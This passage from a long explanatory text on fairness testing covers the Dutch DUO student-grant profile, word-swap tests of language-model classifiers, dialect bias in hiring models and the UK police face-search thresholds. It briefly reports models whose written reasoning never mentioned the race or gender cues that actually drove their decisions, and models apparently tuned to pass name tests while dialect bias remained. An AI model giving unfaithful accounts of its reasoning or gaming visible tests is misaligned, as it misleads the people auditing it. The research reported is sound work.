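Maity and colleagues tried the test on classifiers that predict high incomes from census data without receiving race or gender. To build the distance, they trained two models to predict race and gender from the other inputs, much like the proxy check above. Two people then count as identical if they differ only in the weighted combinations of inputs that those models use. The gender gap in this table is the average of the gaps in the two equalized-odds rates:

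| Classifier | Balanced accuracy | Gender gap | Lower limit of the ratio | Runs judged unfair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 81.7% | 15.1 points | 3.68 | 10 of 10 |
| Network with those combinations removed from its data | 82.5% | 14.7 points | 1.66 | 9 of 10 |
| Classifier trained for group fairness | 80.0% | 0.1 points | 5.71 | 10 of 10 |
| Classifier trained for individual fairness | 76.5% | 7.4 points | 1.02 | 0 of 10 |

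The classifier trained for group fairness almost eliminated the gender gap but did worse than the ordinary network on the individual test. The last classifier's success is less impressive than it looks because it was trained with a distance built the same way as the one in the test.

This test is also sensitive to the similarity measure. Maity and colleagues ran a simulation with two inputs, of which only the second was a legitimate basis for decisions. With the correct measure, which ignored differences in the first input, the result depended on how much weight a classifier gave that input. When they tilted the ignored direction by five and ten degrees, the test began to reject classifiers that gave a large weight to the legitimate input, though it still recognized the fair model in other cases.

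Like ADF, the search needs the classifier's gradients. It can also stop too early and miss a badly treated person. The statistical guarantee limits how often the test wrongly flags a fair classifier, but not how often it passes an unfair one.

### Deciding which differences are legitimate

All three tests require someone to decide which differences between people justify different decisions. Group tests can involve the same choice. Suppose 70% of green applicants and 30% of purple applicants are salaried, and the bank approves 80% of salaried applicants and 40% of the self-employed, whatever their race. The approval rates are then 68% and 52%. Iritie and Lenders describe a method that subtracts the part of the gap that a legitimate difference explains, which here is

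(70% − 30%) × 80% + (30% − 70%) × 40% = 16 points.

If employment status is a legitimate reason, it explains the entire gap. If it isn't, all 16 points count against the bank.

Under European law, whoever uses a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group must justify it. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) explains that such a rule is indirect discrimination unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. For example, the EU's Court of Justice ruled against a Spanish pension rule that disadvantaged part-time workers, more than 80% of whom were women.

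A tester should ask the bank for evidence that each disputed input predicts repayment, and whether a less harmful input would predict it as well. An input must predict repayment to be justified, but that is not enough, since race itself might predict repayment in a society that treats people unequally. The test report should list the differences accepted as legitimate, including who accepted them and why, and give the result under at least one other reasonable measure.

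### The Dutch student-grant case

Dutch students can receive a larger grant if they live away from their parents. Some claimed it while living at home, so from 2012 DUO, the agency that pays the grants, gave each recipient a risk score between 0 and 180. The score depended only on the type of education, the student's age, and the distance between the student's and parents' addresses. Vocational students, younger students and students who lived near their parents got higher scores. Officials worked down the list from the highest score, choosing whom to visit at home.

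In 2023 journalists reported that students with a migrant background seemed to be accused of fraud far more often than other students. Erasmus Magazine's *Students with migrant background particularly affected in alleged DUO fraud cases* describes a survey in which lawyers said that 367 of 376 court cases involved such students. Only 32 of the 70 lawyers approached had shared information, and students who go to court are not a random sample, so the survey was a good reason to investigate but poor evidence about the score. DutchNews.nl (2023) reported a DUO spokesman's reply that the agency did not know students' backgrounds and did not select on them. This reply addressed direct discrimination but not the use of proxies.

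The education minister stopped the risk-based checks and commissioned an investigation from the consultancy PwC. PwC had no data on students' origins, so it used the share of residents with a migration background in each student's neighbourhood. It found that DUO had checked students more often if they came from neighbourhoods where this share was high. In a letter to parliament in March 2024, *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap, 2024), the minister acknowledged indirect discrimination and apologized. The minister also confirmed that origin had never been an input and that the system used fixed rules with no machine learning.

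Better data arrived that May. The national statistics office linked DUO's records to information on where students and their parents were born, and released totals for groups but no individual records. The Dutch foundation Algorithm Audit analysed them. In its terms, a student has a non-European migration background if the student or at least one parent was born outside Europe. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) compares these students with students of Dutch origin:

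| How many times as likely | 2014 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| To be rated high risk | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| To be selected for a check | 6.2 | 3.6 |
| To be selected, if rated high risk | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| To be selected, if rated low risk | 1.8 | 4.2 |

In 2014 they were also 3.0 times as likely to get a home visit that found no misuse.

Based on the 2014 counts, the profile rated about 28% of students with a non-European background as high risk, compared with about 14% of students of Dutch origin. Education level and distance from parents were both strong proxies for background. Students with a non-European background made up 63.3% of grant recipients at the two lowest levels of vocational education and 13.2% of those at university. They made up 42.1% of students living within a kilometre of their parents and 11.1% of those living more than 50 kilometres away. Age had the opposite effect, because these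 students were older on average and the profile gave older students lower scores, but it did not cancel the effect of the other two criteria.

Most of the disparity in selection arose after the profile had scored the students. Even among students rated high risk, officials selected those with a non-European background 5.5 times as often. Algorithm Audit found no sign of prejudice by individual officials. It pointed to possible causes in their instructions, such as the rule against visiting student houses, but did not investigate how the disparity arose. A test of the classifier alone would have shown only the factor of 2.0, not the factor of 6.2.

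The choice between a difference and a ratio matters here too. DUO selected so few students that the gap in selection rates was only about three percentage points, which a five-point tolerance would have allowed. (The audit gives the total selected in 2014 as 2,810, but its breakdown by risk category adds up to 3,180. The gap is about three points either way.)

The 2019 figure of 0.9, which seems to clear the profile, depends on whether the comparison includes students who got no risk rating. These were students whose parents' address was unknown, and about 70% of them had a non-European background. The audit's figures for all students imply that the profile rated about 29% of those with a non-European background as high risk, compared with 30% of everyone else. Without the unrated students, the shares are 48% and 34%.

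By the audit's 2014 counts, DUO recorded misuse by about 60% of the visited students with a non-European background and about 17% of the other students it visited. DUO might have cited this gap in its defence, since checking a group more often explains finding more cases in it but does not by itself explain a higher rate per visit. However, officials had chosen the students on several other grounds, and Algorithm Audit could not check whether the visits were themselves biased. The random samples were too small to compare actual misuse by origin, so the audit leaves that question open. The records of misuse are also doubtful, since DUO was losing one in four court cases, according to Erasmus Magazine.

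The random samples from 2014 and 2017 were more useful for testing the criteria. According to the minister's March letter, age and type of education did not predict misuse well enough. Distance predicted it to some extent, but only at certain distances and only for students in higher education. The minister later told parliament that type of education had not been a justified criterion (Tweede Kamer, 2024). The trade publication Computable reported that the data protection authority also found no objective justification for the criteria and called DUO's use of the algorithm discriminatory and unlawful.

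A pair test could not have found any of this, and situation testing would have had the same trouble as at the bank. Two students with the same education, age and distance always got the same score, so the profile passes situation testing if all three count as legitimate differences. DUO had little basis in the random samples for treating them as legitimate.

Holstege and colleagues later tried to find the problem without data on origin. Their tool repeatedly splits people into clusters with different rates of high-risk ratings, then checks the differences on data that it held back. Applied to the 2014 students, it produced three clusters:

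| Students in cluster | Rated high risk | Estimated share with a non-European background |
|---|---|---|
| 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The tool formed the clusters from the same three inputs that determined the score, so it was bound to find large differences in risk ratings. An auditor could use the clusters to decide which students to look at first, but the evidence of a link with migration background still came from the national statistics.

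In November 2024 the government decided to reverse every fine and repayment resulting from the risk-based checks, because DUO had obtained the evidence unlawfully. A further letter, the education ministry's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026), accepts that the state is liable for the harm. It offers €500 each to about 12,000 people who had only a home visit, and €2,000 each plus interest to about 10,000 who also had to pay a fine or return grant money. The ministry expects compensation to cost €80 million, about half of it for administration, and aims to finish in 2030.

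## Testing classifiers that read text

A pair test on a table changes one field, for example from "male" to "female". A CV or a letter has no such field, so the tester has to change the words that reveal the protected attribute. A changed decision is also weaker evidence of discrimination for text than for a table, because some text classifiers change their answers after almost any edit.

### How a language model classifies

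A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict the next word. To use one as a classifier, a developer writes a prompt, an instruction in ordinary language, and adds the text to judge. For example, in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave models a job posting and a candidate's profile, told them to act as a hiring manager, and asked for a "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. A developer can also get a score from the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no". Smaller models can classify without a prompt after fine-tuning, which is further training on labelled examples.

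Suppose a bank asks applicants to explain in a letter why they want a loan, and a language model sorts the letters into "approve" and "refuse". James writes that he and his wife want to open a bakery. To test for sex discrimination, the tester changes "James" to "Emily" and the pronouns to match, but must also decide whether to change "wife". If "wife" stays, the letter describes a couple of two women, so a changed decision might be due to sexual orientation instead of sex. Changing "wife" to "husband" avoids this.

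Names also suggest age and social class, so a test should use many names. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) used 40 first names for each of eight combinations of race and sex.

### Two word swaps at once

HInter, a tool from Souani, Soremekun and colleagues (2025), in *HINTER*, looks for discrimination that appears only when two attributes change together. It works as follows:

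1. Find a text that contains words from two of three lists, which cover race (116 words), gender (230) and body (98).
2. Replace both words. Also make two versions with only one replacement each.
3. Compare the grammar of each new text with the original, including every word's part of speech and its role in the sentence. Discard the text if they don't match, for example because "him" now stands where "his" should be.
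4. Run the remaining texts through the model. If the double swap changes the output, record an intersectional error. If neither single swap changes it, call the error hidden.

One example is a film review which says that a special heaven awaits people who make the world laugh, and that British moviegoers will recognise one of the actors. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, had to decide whether the review was positive or negative:

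| Who makes the world laugh | Who recognises the actor | GPT-3.5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| People | British moviegoers | Negative |
| People | Pakistani moviegoers | Negative |
| Trans women | British moviegoers | Negative |
| Trans women | Pakistani moviegoers | Positive |

Neither single swap changes the answer, so this is a hidden error, though single swaps starting from the last row would have found it. But the two swapped phrases describe different people, so nobody in the review is a Pakistani trans woman. The example shows that two edits can interact, but not that the model treats an intersectional subgroup differently. In the bank's letters, the tester should make sure both swapped words describe the applicant.

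Souani and colleagues tested 18 models: GPT-3.5, Meta's Llama 2, and 16 smaller ones made by fine-tuning BERT, Legal-BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa on four legal tasks. Overall, 14.61% of the generated inputs exposed an intersectional error, and 16.62% of those errors were hidden. Hidden errors therefore made up about 2.4% of the inputs. The rates varied greatly by task:

| Task | Possible labels | Error rate, all models tested | Error rate, GPT-3.5 |
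|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews: positive or negative | 2 | 5.43% | 7.12% |
| Contract clauses: main topic | 100 | 4.58% | 7.04% |
| US Supreme Court opinions: issue area | 14 | 10.60% | 21.32% |
| European human rights cases: articles violated | 11 | 11.37% | 59.03% |
| EU laws: all relevant topics | 100 | 21.66% | 91.00% |

In the last two tasks the answer can be a list, which can change in many more ways than a yes or no. GPT-3.5 was also bad at choosing topics for EU laws, so its 91% probably reflects unstable guesses more than prejudice. The 14.61% is an average over these very different tasks, so it isn't the rate at which language models discriminate.

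Hadj Kacem, Khanfir and Papadakis (2026), in *Towards a more efficient bias detection in financial language models*, ran HInter on five models that classify financial news as positive, negative or neutral. Across 125,161 pairs, double swaps changed between 0.75% and 5.97% of the answers, depending on the model, and single swaps changed between 0.58% and 6.05%. The hidden share ranged from 4% to 31%. Two of the five models have identical figures in every column, which is odd for different networks. The models are small or built on Llama 2, so these results are weak evidence about the models that companies adopt in 2026.

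The study's practical contribution is a way to save effort. Hadj Kacem and colleagues first ran all the pairs through a small model and ranked them by how much its probabilities changed. The top 20% of pairs contained 73% of the errors made by one of the larger models.

### When the swap changes the meaning

HInter's test oracle assumes that the original and the altered text deserve the same answer. The grammar check, which discarded 97.58% of about 132 million altered texts, supports this assumption only partly, because it can't detect a change of meaning that leaves the grammar intact. In another of the published examples, a reviewer calls the cartoon *The Aristocats* "funny and cute", and HInter changes this to "funny and manly". The sentence passes because both words are adjectives. The word list in the financial study includes a swap from "CEO" to "Assistant", although investors have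 good reason to care more about a chief executive's confidence than an assistant's.

Swapping a word can also change the right answer. A patient's sex affects which diseases are possible, so a medical model that ignored it would be worse. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) therefore measure separately the cases where the demographic fact is relevant. The bank's tester should likewise set aside letters where the swapped word is relevant to repayment, and read a sample of the rest.

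### Counting against a control

Even a swap that preserves the meaning can change an answer for reasons unrelated to the protected attribute. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and 14.9% of DeepSeek-R1's answers changed. When one sentence was paraphrased instead and the gender stayed the same, 14.1% changed. Without the paraphrase test, the 14.9% would look like strong evidence of gender bias.

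A control for the bank needs two extra runs. Suppose the tester has 1,000 letters with men's names. The first extra run repeats the letters unchanged, which measures how much the model varies by chance. The second swaps neutral words, such as "Tuesday" for "Thursday", and alters about as much of the text as the change of sex does. The invented results are:

| Change to the letter | Decisions that change |
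|---|---|
| None, second run | 20 |
| Neutral words | 90 |
| Man to woman | 110 |

A tester with no control would report a causal discrimination score of 11%. The neutral swaps account for all but two percentage points of that score, or 20 decisions. If the changes are independent, an excess that small could easily arise by chance.

The direction of the changes is more informative, because random instability should help women about as often as it hurts them. Suppose 80 of the 110 changes are from approval to refusal and 30 are the other way. McNemar's test, which Gao and colleagues use, gives

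(|80 − 30| − 1)² / (80 + 30) = 21.8,

far above the cutoff of 3.84 for the 5% level. The model does favour men, by a net 50 decisions in 1,000. If the split were 57 to 53, the result would be 0.08, and the 110 changes would be no evidence that it favours either sex. But opposite effects can cancel out here, as they can in a group gap, so the tester should report both the excess and the direction.

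Yang and colleagues applied their control to an earlier study in which two Llama models answered questions about 100 patients. They compared four kinds of edit with paraphrases of matching size in 120 tests, using three questions and five measures. Only five tests were significant after a Bonferroni correction, all for an edit that added expressive language such as "really" and exclamations. None of the gender edits had a significant effect.

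A control paraphrase needs to change about as much text as the edit being tested, because larger paraphrases change more answers. On one question, the share of answers that changed rose from 6% to 14% as the paraphrased portion grew from 5% to 60% of the text. Repeated runs alone are not an adequate control either. Of 24 effects, 14 exceeded the variation between repeated runs, but only 2 of those also exceeded the effect of paraphrasing.

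A test with this control can still detect real bias. In biographies of professors and nurses, changing a man to a woman lowered the odds that the model Qwen3-32B gave to "professor" by about 40%, so a 50% probability would fall to about 38%. Yet the swap changed only 0.7 percentage points more answers than paraphrasing did, because the model usually gave one profession such a high probability that the shift didn't change its answer. Testers who can see the probabilities should use them. A swap that changes no more answers than paraphrasing also doesn't prove that a model is fair, since a paraphrase may alter the meaning slightly and so change more answers than it should, and 100 patients is a small sample.

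Models whose judgments change at similar rates in a demographic test can differ greatly when those rates are compared with a baseline. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) tested models that grade call-centre workers. Demographic changes altered 10.57% of the judgments by Claude 3.5 Haiku and 10.88% of those by DeepSeek-R1. The baseline rates from repeated runs were 0.00% for Claude and 9.00% for DeepSeek, so run-to-run instability could explain most of DeepSeek's figure but none of Claude's.

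Instability can produce hidden errors too. If 29% of texts were so borderline that any edit changed the answer half the time, independently of other edits, and the remaining texts never changed, double swaps would change 14.5% of answers. In a quarter of those cases, neither single swap would change the answer. HInter's figures, 14.61% and 16.62% respectively, are not far from these. Some of HInter's errors may well be real discrimination, but without neutral swaps nobody can tell how many.

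An unstable model can be unfair to individuals even if it doesn't consistently favour any group. Nghiem and colleagues had four models write nearly a million summaries of CVs that differed only in the name. They compared how much the summaries varied between names with how much they varied between two runs for the same name. The facts were largely stable, but the evaluative wording varied somewhat more between names than between runs. When another model made hiring judgments from the summaries, the differences did not consistently favour any group. This system would pass a group test, although a candidate's chances could still depend on their name.

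### Screening CVs by race and sex

Language models don't all favour the same groups when they screen CVs. Gao and colleagues tested 14 models with pairs of candidates for 6,006 real job postings. They used names typical of Black and white Americans, and crossed race with sex. These are some of the gaps in interview rates, in percentage points:

| Model | White minus Black | Male minus female |
|---|---|---|
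| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured white and male candidates. It chose only the white candidate in 953 of 24,024 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443, a difference of 510 pairs, or 2.12 percentage points. Every later model either showed no significant racial gap or favoured Black candidates, by up to 3.01 points. Most also favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, had no significant racial or gender gap.

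The claim of a reversal since 2023 rests on a single early model. The study also reports race and sex separately, so it could miss a penalty that falls only on Black men. Such a penalty is plausible, since *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) describes a large 2025 experiment by An and colleagues in which several models scored female names higher but Black male names lower.

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, looked for such combined effects in 29 models and 177 occupations. They stated each candidate's race, sex and disability outright instead of using names. The 20 models that had been further trained to follow instructions and human norms selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than otherwise identical white ones, but disabled candidates 6% less often than others. The interaction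 between race and sex was not significant, so the two advantages roughly multiply, and a Black woman would be selected about 22% more often than an otherwise identical white man. This is an average, so a particular model could still penalize one combination.

Ten of the models also had versions without the further training. Comparing the two versions, Wang and colleagues found that the training had made the advantages for women and Black candidates about five times as large and the disability penalty about two and a half times as large. In earlier experiments, human employers gave Black candidates 32% fewer positive responses than white ones, and disabled candidates 41% fewer than others.

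Results from the United States may not apply elsewhere. *Can AI Judge You?* cites one Indian study in which models shortlisted dominant-caste names more often, and another that found no significant effect from swapping names associated with gender, caste and region in interview transcripts. It also cites an audit in which the order of the candidates mattered about as much as their demographics. If a model compares two candidates side by side, the tester should run each pair in both orders.

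### Dialect and other indirect cues

A model can pass every name test and still treat people differently because of how they write. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, shows this with 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. In one experiment, only the name in a short biography changed. In the other, the same self-introduction appeared in Standard American English and in African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. The question in both was whether the person was hireable:

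| Cue | Average change in "yes" answers | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Black name instead of white name | +3.1 points | Positive in all 19 models |
| African American English instead of Standard American English | −30.5 points | Negative in all 19 models |

The dialect experiment used only 15 pairs of introductions, but 14 of the 19 models showed a significant penalty. Törnberg suggests that developers have trained their models to pass the name test, which is easy to run and attracts publicity, and have overcorrected on it but left the dialect penalty in place. The before-and-after comparison by Wang and colleagues fits the first half of this explanation.

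Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues ran a similar experiment earlier, in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024). They gave 12 models texts in African American English, such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and the same sentence with "I am", then asked about the speaker. The models were less likely to associate speakers of the dialect with jobs overall, especially jobs that require a degree, such as professor or psychologist. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4's strongest associations with these speakers were all negative, even though their strongest associations were all positive when the researchers asked directly about African Americans.

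Changing the dialect of a text alters much more of it than changing a name, so the test needs a stronger control. Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and texts with random errors, and found that neither a general bias against dialects nor a bias against non-standard writing could adequately explain the results. The bank's tester could likewise include letters in another regional dialect.

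Later work has extended the finding. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested housing judgments with two American and two Nigerian varieties of English and found bias related to both race and the prestige of the variety. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that naming the dialect in the prompt often made the bias worse, contrary to earlier work.

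Word associations are another indirect test. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that models can pass direct tests of social bias and still make stereotyped associations. One of its prompts, reproduced in *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?* (Jessica, 2024), tells the model to write either "Julia" or "Ben" after words such as "home", "wedding" and "management". A model that writes "Julia" after the family words and "Ben" after the office words has followed a stereotype without being asked about women.

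However, the prompt forces the model to choose between the names, and an association is not a decision about a person. Jessica notes that the associations did predict the models' answers in related decision tasks. If the bank found a stereotyped association, it would have a reason to test pairs of letters on that theme, but it would not yet have found discrimination.

The rest of the prompt also affects the result. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) first used simple hiring prompts that warned against bias, and found racial gaps below two percentage points in four open models. When they added a company's name, location and a description of its culture, the gap for Mistral Small rose from 2 to 11 points, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed gaps of 6 to 9 points. All the racial gaps favoured Black candidates,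 and the smaller gaps by sex favoured women.

Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the racial gap, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. The written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision depended on the demographic cue, and the reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

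They also replaced the names with membership of a college's alumni network. Models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, over those from Georgetown and Emory. The colleges differ in other ways, but the gap shrank greatly when the researchers suppressed the models' internal signal for race, which they had located using other texts. Deleting names from CVs is therefore not enough to hide race from a language model.

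The wording of a job advert can reverse the direction of a model's bias. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that inclusive language led some models to favour non-white candidates, while mentions of "cultural fit" led some to penalize them. A tester should therefore use the employer's own prompt and adverts, and repeat the test when either changes. The bank's tester should do the same with the bank's lending instructions, because results from a simplified prompt may not hold for the real one.

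## Testing a classifier already in use

A bank can test its classifier carefully before release and still find a gap between groups a year later, even if it hasn't changed the program. The decisions also depend on who applies, where the bank sets its cutoff and what its staff do with the output.

### What changes after release

Suppose the bank's classifier approves 70% of salaried applicants and 40% of self-employed ones, whatever their sex. In the test data, 20% of the men and 20% of the women are self-employed, so it approves 64% of each. The bank then advertises to women who run small businesses, and soon 60% of its female applicants are self-employed. The women's approval rate falls to 52%, 12 percentage points below the men's.

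Moving the cutoff can do the same. Suppose 70% of men and 68% of women score above 50, but only 40% of men and 25% of women score above 60. If the bank raises its cutoff from 50 to 60 to reduce losses, the gap between men and women grows from 2 percentage points to 15.

Staff can also create a gap. Suppose the classifier approves half the men and half the women who apply, and loan officers can overturn its refusals. If they overturn 30% of the men's refusals and 10% of the women's, the final approval rates are 65% and 55%. In the DUO case, too, most of the disparity arose after the risk profile had scored the students. The tester should therefore compare the final decisions as well as the classifier's outputs.

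Both comparisons require knowing who belongs to which group. Test data usually include the protected attributes, but live applications often don't.

### Finding out who belongs to which group

The simplest method is to ask applicants their race, but those who answer may differ from those who don't. Suppose the bank approves 600 of 1,000 green applicants and 400 of 1,000 purple ones, then sends everyone a survey about race. Of the approved applicants in each group, 80% reply. Of the refused applicants, 40% of the green ones reply but only 20% of the purple ones. Among those who reply, 480 of 640 green applicants (75%) and 320 of 440 purple ones (73%) were approved, so the gap appears to be two points instead of 20. Asking before the decision, on a form that neither the classifier nor the loan officers see, avoids most of this problem.

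A national statistics office can instead link the bank's records to data it already holds, as the Dutch office did for DUO. Nobody has to reply, but some records won't match, and the tester has to accept the office's categories. In the DUO data, a student whose grandparents came from Morocco but whose parents were born in the Netherlands did not count as having a migration background. The office may also release only totals, so each new subgroup needs another request.

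The last resort is to infer the attribute from names and addresses. Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are purple, and 30% of purple people and 80% of green people live in the north of the city. For someone in the south with that surname, the weights are 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 for purple and 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for green, so the chance of being purple is 0.28/(0.28 + 0.12), or 70%. For someone in the north with the same surname, it is 20%.

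Wrong guesses usually make a gap look smaller. Let a be the share of people labelled purple who really are purple, and b the share of those labelled green who really are green. If the bank treats mislabelled people like others of their true race, then

measured gap = (a + b − 1) × true gap.

With a = 0.7 and b = 0.9, a true gap of ten points appears as six. A tester who knows a and b, perhaps from a survey of a few hundred applicants, can divide the measured gap by 0.6 to recover the true one.

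However, this correction fails when the classifier uses the same information as the guess. The district bank approves every northerner and nobody else, which produces a true gap of 50 points. A tester who labels all northerners green and all southerners purple would measure a gap of 100.

Some classifiers accept any input, so the tester can recruit people who report their own attributes. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, did this to test police face searches.

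### The UK police face search

British police can compare an image of an unknown suspect, such as a CCTV still, with about 19 million custody photographs. A program made by Cognitec gives each pair of images a similarity score and returns the photographs that score above a threshold as possible matches. A false match mainly puts the person in the custody photograph at risk, because they could become a suspect.

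The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies*, which the Home Office published in December 2025, describes a test with 401 volunteers from the police cadets and from agencies for actors and extras. The laboratory added their pictures to about 180,000 real custody photographs, roughly 30,000 for each sex in each of three ethnic groups.

It then ran two kinds of search. In 3,513 searches the database held another picture of the volunteer, and the best match was correct in 3,510. In another 3,914 searches it did not, so any match was false. The false positive rate is the share of these searches that returned at least one person above the threshold:

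| Threshold | True match found | False positives, white | Asian | Black | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% | 6.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% | 26.8% |

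At a threshold of 0.80, the 5.5% for Black subjects is an average of two very different rates. The rate for Black men, 0.4%, is lower than the 5.3% for Asian men, while the rate for Black women is 9.9%. Applying the bank's five-point tolerance to the laboratory's rates and standard errors gives four comparisons with three different verdicts:

| Comparison at 0.80 | Gap | 90% interval | Equivalence test |
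|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 2.3 points | 0.6 to 4.0 | Equal enough |
| Black and white subjects | 5.5 points | 3.0 to 7.9 | Unresolved |
| Black and white women | 9.8 points | 5.5 to 14.1 | Too large |
| Black and white men | 0.4 points | −0.1 to 0.9 | Equal enough |

A tester who compared results only by sex would pass the program. A five-point tolerance is also generous when an error can make someone a suspect, so a police force should probably choose a stricter one.

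At a threshold of 0.85, every gap in the table is below two points, and the program would pass. Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 widens the gap between Black and white subjects from 5.5 points to 39.4, but reduces the ratio from about 140 to 4.4. Someone who reported only the ratio could present the lower threshold as an improvement.

The ratio at 0.80 is also very uncertain. The standard error for white subjects equals their rate, 0.04%, as it would if there had been a single false match among all their searches. The often-quoted finding that false positives were almost 100 times as common for Black women as for white women therefore probably depends on one search. The difference of 9.8 points is much more certain.

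Several photographs of one person also give less information than the same number of photographs of different people. If the volunteers supplied equal numbers of photographs, the 60 Black women account for about 590 of the searches for false matches. But the standard error of their false-match rate is 2.6 percentage points, which is as large as it would be with only about 130 independent searches.

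These rates don't carry over directly to police work. The volunteers' pictures were mostly sharp and well posed, unlike many CCTV stills. The real database is also about 100 times as large as the test database and has a different mix of people. If that mix follows the arrest figures the laboratory cites, the real database holds about six times as many photographs of Black women as the test database did, and more than 400 times as many of white men. White men's false positive rate could therefore rise much more than Black women's.

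Who the police search for also affects who is falsely matched. With a threshold of 0.70 and equal numbers of searches for each group, Black women made up 37% of the top false matches. When the laboratory reweighted the searches to follow arrests, their share fell to 9%. The laboratory concluded that the choice of search images can matter more than bias in the program. But Black women accounted for only 1% of those arrests, so they were still greatly overrepresented among the false matches.

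### How police forces chose the threshold

Police chiefs had learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the report appeared. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the council reversed its decision the following month.

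The two percentages don't show how many of the lost matches were correct. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 removed more than nine-tenths of the false positives and lowered the true match rate by only 1.6 percentage points. Blurred CCTV images tend to score lower, so the police probably lost a larger share of true matches. A force could have checked a sample of old searches to see whether the matches that the new threshold removed had led to the right person.

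The Home Office and the council refused to disclose the current threshold. However, the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports that, at the police's setting, the program finds a true match in over 99% of searches where there is one. Judging by the laboratory's results, this suggests a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, the range in which the racial gaps are large. The *Summary* describes the bias as arising "in a limited set of circumstances".

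The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, had been in regular contact with the Home Office and the police. But its deputy commissioner said in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that the ICO had heard of the bias only the week before. She called this disappointing and asked the Home Office for urgent clarity.

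The Home Office had by then bought a replacement program, which it told Wilding and Boffey had "no statistically significant bias". In its own summary, it says only that the replacement "can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation". That was also true of the old program, at least for false positives, because the laboratory found the differences at 0.85 too small to be significant. Whether a difference is significant also depends on the size of the test. If the false positive rate were really 3% for Black women and zero for white women, a test with 60 Black women and the same scatter as before would show a significant difference only about half the time. A buyer should ask for the rates and intervals at the threshold the police will use.

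The Home Office's main safeguard is that a trained operator and then an investigating officer check every possible match. The laboratory did not test this step. If the checks removed 95% of false matches for every group, they would prevent most of the harm but leave the ratio between groups unchanged. At a threshold of 0.80, 10,000 searches for women who are not in the database would then leave about 50 false matches if the women were Black and about one at most if they were white.

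The police inspectorate examined how well the checks work and published its findings in November 2026. According to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article from a company that sells face comparison software, police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. The inspectors found that some officers relied on possible matches without checking them sufficiently, and that the program was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. They also found that police did not always record their use of the system, so nobody can calculate how often the checks fail for each group.

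As of November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knows how many people they had questioned after a false match. Muncaster (2026) reported in *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* that the regulator had called on police to follow its recommendations. The Home Office then promised new safeguards and an independent watchdog in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

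### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam prepared more thoroughly than the police did but still had to stop. The city began developing Smart Check, a classifier that flagged welfare applications for investigation, in 2019. An investigator could then demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. The model used 15 inputs, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out sex, age and nationality. It gave each application a score and flagged those above 0.56.

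Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses results that the city calculated for the journalists, because privacy law prevented it from sharing individual records. The first version of the model produced these rates:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% | 18.5 points |
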